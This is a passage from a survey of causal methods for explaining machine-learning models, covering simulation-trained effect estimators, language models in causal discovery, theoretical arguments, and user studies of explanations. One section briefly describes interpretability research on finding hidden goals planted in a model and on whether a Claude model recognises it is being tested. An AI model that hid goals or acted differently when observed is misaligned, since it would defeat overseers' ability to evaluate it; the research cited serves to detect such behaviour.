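False arrows did little harm, probably because the method fits a strength to each arrow, and that strength is close to zero where there is no real dependence. A reversed arrow joins two genes that really are associated, so fitting does not correct it. This is a problem for learned graphs, because observational data determine the direction of arrows least well. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* also lists sensitivity to a wrong graph among its limitations. Ng and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables and leave a fuller treatment of uncertain graphs to future work.

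### Networks trained on simulated causal models

A recent alternative skips the graph and trains a network to go straight from a table of data to causal effects. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the effect of feature i as

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y,

where each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. The effect is therefore the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when someone moves the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. If X is the only cause of Y and the relationship is linear, τ is twice their correlation.

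Real datasets rarely come with the true effects, so Flaxman and colleagues use simulated data. Each training step draws several SCMs at random from 11 families, which include linear equations, curves, small neural networks and systems with hidden confounders. The program generates a table of 512 rows from each SCM and calculates every τᵢ, either by a formula or by simulating the interventions. The network, a transformer with 14.2 million parameters, receives only the table and a label for the outcome column, and is trained to predict all the effects by reducing the squared error. After 150,000 training steps, which took about 15 hours on one processor, it can process a new table in a fraction of a second. Its input doesn't include a prediction model f, so its output explains the process that generated the data rather than a model's predictions.

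What such a network learns depends on the prior, the mix of SCMs it is trained on. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so an ideal network returns the average of τ over the SCMs in the prior, weighted by their probability given the table. Flaxman and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, this average approaches the truth as the table grows if all the SCMs that fit the data equally well have the same effects. If their effects differ, it approaches an average over those SCMs weighted by the prior alone.

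One example uses two normal variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X on Y is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is 0. With equal prior weights, the ideal answer is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.36 in both cases. No method that uses only the table can guarantee a smaller error in the worse case. Doubling the correlation to give an answer of 1.2 produces no error in the first case but a squared error of 1.44 in the second. A prior that made X → Y three times as likely as Y → X would change the ideal answer to 0.9 with the same data.

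On new SCMs with five features, FADO's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 for linear systems and 0.74 for linear systems with hidden confounders. When plain correlation with the outcome was used as the estimate, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60, respectively. A second test, with somewhat different noise, compared more methods. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

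| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, other noise | Polynomial | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Plain correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM is almost perfect when its assumptions hold but does poorly with normally distributed noise. FADO does well over a wider range of conditions, but it was helped by being tested on SCMs from the same families as its training data. As the theory predicts, it does worst with normally distributed noise and hidden confounders.

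Flaxman and colleagues then compared FADO with TreeSHAP on five simple graphs, averaging over 50 SCMs for each.

| Feature | True effect | FADO | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Cause that acts only through another feature | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
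| Effect of the outcome and of another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

TreeSHAP's figures reasonably describe f, which does use effects of the outcome to predict it. FADO separates causes from non-causes here, but it estimates each real effect at only about half its size. The correlations in the previous table do not show this underestimation, because halving every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged.

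FADO did much worse on real data from a marketing experiment, in which a retailer had randomly sent customers an e-mail advertisement or nothing and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a noisy copy of the outcome (a "leak"), a column correlated with the e-mail, and three columns of pure noise. FADO had to find the effect of the e-mail without knowing which column was the treatment. It correctly estimated the effects of the noise columns at about zero, but it failed the two most important parts of the test. It estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, whereas the experiment had measured +0.22, and it estimated the leak's effect at +1.03, although the leak has none. TreeSHAP also ranked the leak first.

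FADO failed in other tests too. When the researchers combined real features with simulated outcomes, FADO estimated average effects of 0.35 to 1.12 for leaks, compared with almost 2 for plain correlation. In a laboratory light tunnel where experimenters had set each light at random, FADO's largest estimated effect, 0.92, was for an infrared sensor that only responds to the lights. It estimated an effect of 0.66 for blue light, but the measured effect was 1.70.

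Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. This is a modest achievement, because in a randomised trial, subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's gives the right answer from the same data. FADO's 95 per cent intervals are also unreliable, containing the true effect only 25 per cent of the time for real causes in linear systems with normal noise. At present, FADO is more useful for suggesting which features to investigate than for estimating what an intervention would do.

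Related networks estimate the effect of one chosen treatment. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), they differ mainly in the causal structures their priors allow. Do-PFN trains on a broad range of SCMs, whether or not the effect is identifiable. A narrower prior can make the effect identifiable by assumption, but the estimates are then valid only for data that meet that assumption. The paper also recommends training on each simulated person's outcomes both with and without treatment, a pair that no real dataset contains. Noise that affects both outcomes equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the network can learn the effect from fewer simulated people. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) extends the approach to sensitivity analysis, where the output should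 be a range.

### Language models as causal experts

A language model might supply the graph, since much of what people know about causes is written down. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that these models only recite causal facts from their training text. They describe a "meta SCM", whose variables contain causal facts about other SCMs. For example, a model can learn the sentence "smoking causes cancer" from people who wrote it down, without learning anything about lungs. The researchers conjecture that this explains why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly.

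A model that only repeats causal facts from its training text could still be useful, as a textbook is. The argument matters more if someone wants the model to work out a new causal relationship. Corr2Cause, a benchmark from 2023, tests this by describing correlations and independences among variables, then asking whether a causal claim holds in every causal graph that fits them. The variables have names like A and B, so memorised facts don't help. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a score of only 29.1 out of 100 for GPT-4. Other models scored well after training on the task but failed when the variables had new names.

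Newer models do far better. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, gave models instructions for the PC algorithm. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, scored 85.4, and 88.6 when it had to write out the graph before answering. Writing out the graph raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 77.5 to 86.5, and most of the gain remained when the variables were renamed. When the researchers hid the question's data and substituted a graph that implied the opposite answer, Qwen changed its answer 90 per cent of the time, so it was using the graph. Language models can therefore now reason from correlations to causes, at least for up to six variables. But ordinary software can apply the same rules without mistakes, and neither can infer more than the independences imply.

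A language model's usefulness for filling in missing directions depends on whether it knows the subject. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual tests of this are flawed, because the model may have memorized the test graph. Given only the name and variables of Asia, a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow. The paper measures accuracy by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. A method using a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training data ended. Combining the language model with PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Some of the shortfall may come from the Alzheimer's graph itself,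 since the five experts behind it disagreed considerably and an arrow needed only two votes to be included.

The same flaw affects a more recent result. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reconstructs the Asia network almost perfectly. An older model had already memorised this network, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would do on a new problem. The paper's findings about weaker models are more informative, because they show these models proposing too many arrows, such as a direct one from smoking to breathlessness that skipped the diseases in between. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.29 with only the variable names to 0.84 with full descriptions, but the descriptions included part of the graph. By contrast, *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, found no evidence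 in its own checks that its results came from memorised graphs.

Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent recall by disguising the names, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". They used three small models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on their 26 networks.

| Source | True arrows found | Direction correct, of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical search | 80% | 77% |
| Language models | 60% | 96% |

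Averaging the two sources gave a better graph than either alone in 22 of the 26 networks. This makes sense, because data are a good guide to which variables are connected, and general knowledge to which came first. The disguise may have let some hints through, however, because another language model wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing the correct graph. Almost a third of the false arrows again stood for indirect effects.

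*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared graphs with an expert's. Graphs from GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 contained more of the true links than graphs from statistical search, but also more false ones. This trade-off is favorable for Causal Integrated Gradients at least, because false arrows did much less harm than missing or reversed ones.

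*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) proposes that a language model should only guide the search, while statistical tests determine whether an arrow exists and which way it points. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that a causal conclusion is valuable only if people know which data and assumptions support it, and that patterns in text are not evidence of that kind. This is a good reason to record which arrows came from a language model, but a weaker reason to leave the directions of arrows to statistical tests. The tests often cannot determine direction, and the language models were right 96 per cent of the time on networks from published research. However, the Alzheimer's result suggests that the models will be less reliable on questions that scientists have only just begun to study.

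## Whether explanation needs a causal model

Since causal graphs are often this uncertain, it matters whether anyone needs one to explain a prediction. Karimi argues that everyone does, because explainable AI is causal inference under another name. The argument starts from six questions, with two each about the data, the model and the decision:

1. What explains how the data are distributed?
2. What factors generate the data?
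3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did the model make this decision for this input?
6. Why would a different input have led to a different decision?

Karimi matches the three pairs of questions to association, intervention and counterfactuals. An answer is accurate and complete only if it is exactly what the true SCM implies. One theorem states that the true SCM is sufficient to answer all six questions, and another states that it is necessary.

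### Testing the two theorems

The sufficiency theorem assumes a graph without cycles, well-defined noise and no unmeasured confounders. Its proof takes each question in turn and uses the fact that an SCM determines every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability for its variables. The theorem therefore follows almost directly from Karimi's definition of a complete answer. The assumption about confounders seems unnecessary for the theorem, because Karimi's SCMs include a joint distribution over the noise, which can represent hidden common causes, but it matters to someone who has to learn the SCM from data.

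According to the necessity theorem, a model that differs from the true SCM in any equation, or in the noise distribution, gets at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof assumes that the questions are "separating", meaning that any two different SCMs in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one question. The theorem just restates this assumption for the case where one of the two SCMs is the true one. Karimi defends the assumption mainly for SCMs whose graphs differ but are Markov equivalent.

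Some pairs of SCMs violate the assumption. Suppose we change the glucose equation to G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y − U. Since U is normal with mean 0, this SCM agrees with the original on every question about breakfast, diabetes and glucose. The patient with a reading of 140 now has U = 9 instead of −9, but the reading without breakfast would still have been 116. We could exclude such pairs from the class, but then we would be requiring only that an SCM give the right answers, not that it have the true equations.

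The theorem also covers all six questions together, while a person usually asks only one. Someone who wants to know how the clerk's mistake changed the score needs the formula for f, but doesn't need to know whether breakfast raises glucose. Karimi can reply that the formula is an SCM of the program rather than of the world. That is reasonable, but makes the claim much weaker, since a developer already has that SCM.

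The proof sometimes confuses the output of the model f with the real outcome it predicts. To show that the third question needs causal knowledge, Karimi warns that the output might cause the inputs, or that a hidden variable might affect both. This can happen with a real outcome such as diabetes. But the output of f does not cause its inputs, and anyone who can run the program can set the inputs and observe the output.

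### The true model as an ideal

Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and describes the true SCM as an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given data distribution. That classifier is normally unknown, but it defines what real classifiers approximate. Karimi admits that this replaces the hard problem of explanation with the equally hard problem of finding causes, but argues that researchers would do better to work on that problem openly than to keep inventing explanation methods without a rigorous way to judge them.

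The comparison is imperfect because SCMs have no general equivalent of a test error. We can tell which of two classifiers is closer to the best possible one by counting their errors on new data. But two SCMs can predict new observational data equally well and still predict different effects of interventions, as the three SCMs with correlation 0.8 do. Experiments can settle some of these differences, but not all the ones about individuals. Karimi lists the effect of approximation errors on explanations as an open research question.

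People who agree to use causal language can still disagree about which explanation is right. Karimi criticises LIME for changing inputs independently, which ignores the causal graph that produced them. Janzing and colleagues had defended changing some of a program's inputs while leaving the others alone. Both arguments are causal, and causal language at least makes it easy to see that they conflict because Karimi's is about the world and Janzing's is about the program.

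### Explaining one event

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, also define explanation with SCMs, but they aim to explain single events rather than find the whole SCM. They point out that data almost never identify the whole SCM, and that its equations would often be too intricate to serve as an explanation. They follow the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history.

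A question has to include a comparison before it has a definite answer. "Why is US growth 2 per cent?" has one answer if economists expected 5 per cent and another if the economy is shrinking elsewhere. Lee and colleagues compare the actual case with a random one. For a set of variables Z, their natural total effect is

NTE(Z) = O(z, u) − E[O(Z′, u)],

where O is the outcome, u is the noise in this case, z contains the actual values of Z, and Z′ contains the values from a randomly chosen case. If the evidence does not determine u, they average over the possibilities. They then use the Shapley formula, with NTE as the value function, to divide the total effect among the variables. They call the results counterfactual Shapley values.

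A patient with diabetes ate 100 g for breakfast and had a reading of 156, so U = −9. With a random person's breakfast and diabetes status, the patient's reading would have averaged 85 + 24 + 6 − 9 = 106. The total effect is 50 points, of which breakfast gets 0.4 × (100 − 60) = 16 and diabetes gets 40 × (1 − 0.15) = 34. If half the population had diabetes, it would get only 20. Diabetes gets more credit when it is rarer, which reflects a finding from psychology that people prefer abnormal causes. For example, people don't usually explain a forest fire by the presence of oxygen.

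The individual's noise can greatly change the Shapley value. In the earlier example, a patient received a treatment and died, and half of all patients survive with or without the treatment. The ordinary causal Shapley value of the treatment is zero because it averages over the population. If the treatment killed this patient, the counterfactual value for survival is 0 − ½ = −½, since half of the comparison cases are untreated and this patient would have survived in those. If the treatment made no difference, the value is zero. We cannot tell from a trial which is true, so we can only place the value between −½ and 0. Lee and colleagues likewise report bounds in an experiment on images of coloured digits.

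They prove that their values meet three requirements. First, a variable gets no credit if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case consistent with the evidence. Second, in almost all SCMs, a variable gets some credit if any method that meets the first requirement would give it some. Third, more abnormal causes get more credit. The first requirement is hard to dispute, but whether the third is appropriate depends on the purpose of the explanation, since an engineer who wants to fix a fault may not care how common it is.

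### Judging explanations by their use

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what it lets people do. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering networks. The team had been disappointed by progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

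The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger safety goal. One task is to find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model, and another is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simply steering the model's activations was more effective than complex methods.

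This view is less opposed to causal explanation than it seems. Someone who predicts that a new prompt will stop a behaviour, and then tries it, has tested a claim about an intervention without needing a complete SCM.

The main risk is that the choice of task determines which explanations pass. For example, the faulty explanation of the adding network with an unused neuron would pass if the task were to steer the network's output, but fail if the task were to remove its ability to add.

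A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where research on the insides of networks proved useful, including one in which causal abstraction improved the steering of language models. These successes don't show how often such research is useful, but they are a reason not to judge all of it by its immediate results.

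Karimi also accepts that the amount of causal knowledge needed depends on the purpose. Associations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. For example, an auditor can see from a lender's records that it refuses women more often than men, and can decide without an SCM that this deserves investigation. Fixing the problem is harder because other inputs may carry the same information as gender.

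### Scientific explanations from predictive models

Scientists often want a model to explain the world as well as predict it. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Its record seems to justify believing its next prediction, but it is a separate question whether the model also helps anyone understand protein folding.

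Buijsman answers questions of this kind with the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which a scientific explanation gives a cause and also shows what would have happened if things had been different. Machine learning can provide such explanations if researchers build the models for causal inference. Besides learning causal graphs, they can use double machine learning, a method developed by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, to estimate the strength of an effect. In the linear case, the equations are

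Y = θT + g(X) + E₁ and T = m(X) + E₂,

where T is the treatment, Y is the outcome, X contains the confounders and θ is the effect we want. One model predicts T from X and another predicts Y from X. Regressing what is left of Y on what is left of T then gives θ.

Suppose T = X + E₂ and Y = 2T + 3X + E₁, where X and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Regressing Y on T alone gives a coefficient of 3.5, because the coefficient includes part of the effect of X. The best prediction of T from X is X, which leaves a remainder of E₂. The best prediction of Y from X is 5X, which leaves 2E₂ + E₁. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives the correct effect of T on Y, which is 2. This works only if X contains all the confounders, so the method still depends on a causal graph.

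Buijsman's example of a successful explanation is a 2022 study of oil spills. The researchers drew a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate the effects in it. They found that chemical dispersants increased the number and productivity of the microbial cells that break down oil. The dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water.

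Buijsman is more doubtful about standard predictive models. PkANN, a neural network used in cosmology, reproduces simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe with an error below 1 per cent. But the explanation comes from the physics in the simulations, and the network only speeds up the calculation. Another network that predicts climate change violates the conservation of energy, especially outside the conditions of its training data. A model can therefore predict well without representing the laws that would explain its predictions.

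Causal abstraction might offer a way to get explanations from such models. In 2023, researchers used it to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, judged whether a price was within a given range. Simple SCMs with at most two intermediate variables matched the model's behaviour in 85 per cent of tests. Buijsman suggests that SCMs extracted in this way could be candidate explanations of the world. But an SCM extracted from the pneumonia model would still have an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death. It would be wrong about the disease even though it described the model correctly, so scientists would need to test it with interventions before believing it.

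### Do people think in causal models?

Even a correct SCM may not match how people think. Karimi discusses the objection that people understand the physical world through objects and forces, not through graphs of variables. They ask what would have happened if an object had been absent, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. These questions are hard to express in an SCM because someone has to define its variables in advance.

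*Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that turns SCMs into sentences. In its example, Hans is 93, eats well, and has poor health and mobility. The algorithm starts from mobility, works back along the arrows, and compares each value with the average. Old age tends to worsen health, and Hans's health is bad, so the algorithm writes "because". A good diet should improve health, but his is bad, so it writes "although". If a variable has several causes, it adds "mostly" to the strongest. In the finished sentence, Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, despite his good diet.

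When a graph-learning program supplied the SCM instead, the sentence gave Hans's good food habits as the main cause of his bad health. A reader who knew nothing about causal graphs could tell there was a mistake.

They also showed 22 people the variables from four everyday examples and asked them which caused which. The answers formed a few clusters of similar graphs, but varied more when there were more variables. Some people drew loops, for instance because treatment speeds up recovery and recovery then reduces the need for treatment. An SCM without cycles can represent this only by using separate variables for different times.

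Zečević and colleagues regard the agreement as evidence that people's mental models overlap with SCMs. But the survey asked about causes and effects, so the answers would have formed graphs regardless of how the participants normally think. The survey also did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

### What user studies have found

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether explanations help. They showed 127 people a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using five features such as weight and units drunk. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units.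 The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without any help.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. People given counterfactuals were more satisfied and trusted the app more than people given causal statements, though neither group differed significantly from the control group in satisfaction or trust. One likely reason is that "because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds a number on the other side of the limit. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of information as well as different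 wording.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the content of the two kinds of explanation more closely, with phrases such as "fewer units" and "many units". They also presented the same cases as chemical safety decisions, a subject few participants knew. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the app's answers any better. Familiarity with the subject made more difference, as participants predicted 66 per cent of the answers correctly for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals.

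In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactuals now led to more accurate decisions overall. Accuracy was clearly higher with counterfactuals in eight of the 16 cases, but with causal statements in six.

Two further experiments, with 370 people in total, used an app that was always wrong. Participants rated its explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they could recognise a bad explanation only when they knew the subject. Causal explanations from a wrong graph may likewise sound convincing to anyone who doesn't already know the causes.

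In both studies, a "causal" explanation was just a sentence containing "because". Celar and Byrne note that AI researchers often reserve the term for cases where a causal model is available. The results therefore show how people respond to the wording, but not whether explanations from an SCM are better than explanations from associations.

A newer study compares counterfactuals with feature importance scores. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Participants saw no explanation, importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature. The experiment had three parts:

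- With the AI's prediction and the explanation on the screen, only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the control group.
- Without either, no group was significantly better at estimating prices or at predicting what the AI would say.
- When participants could choose between the AI's estimate and their own, only the group with ranges relied on the AI significantly more than the control group did. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

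Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, yet they conclude that ranges are clearly superior. In the first part, single counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so the gap between them and ranges could be due to chance. The extra reliance on the AI probably helped here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but it could have done harm with a worse model.

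*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a related point about earlier experiments, which measured how accurate people were when working with an AI. People can do better on such a test because they trust the AI more, even if they understand it no better. This could explain why, in the house price study, ranges helped people when they could see the AI's prediction but did not help them predict the AI's output.

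Some studies do use explanations from causal models. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts rated explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. A causal graph of an agent's overall behaviour averaged 4.50 for helping the experts understand it and 3.75 for being sufficient, while causal models of particular situations averaged 4.63 and 4.38. One expert said that users might want the overall graph to show the direction of each effect. These ratings show that the experts liked the explanations, but not that they understood the agents better than they would have with a simpler method. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an app for insulin doses, in which people who read rule-based explanations felt they understood the app better but were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

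None of these experiments compared how well one group acted on explanations from a correct SCM with how well another group acted on explanations from associations. Recourse would be a good setting for such a test, because advice that ignores how one feature affects another can fail when someone follows it.
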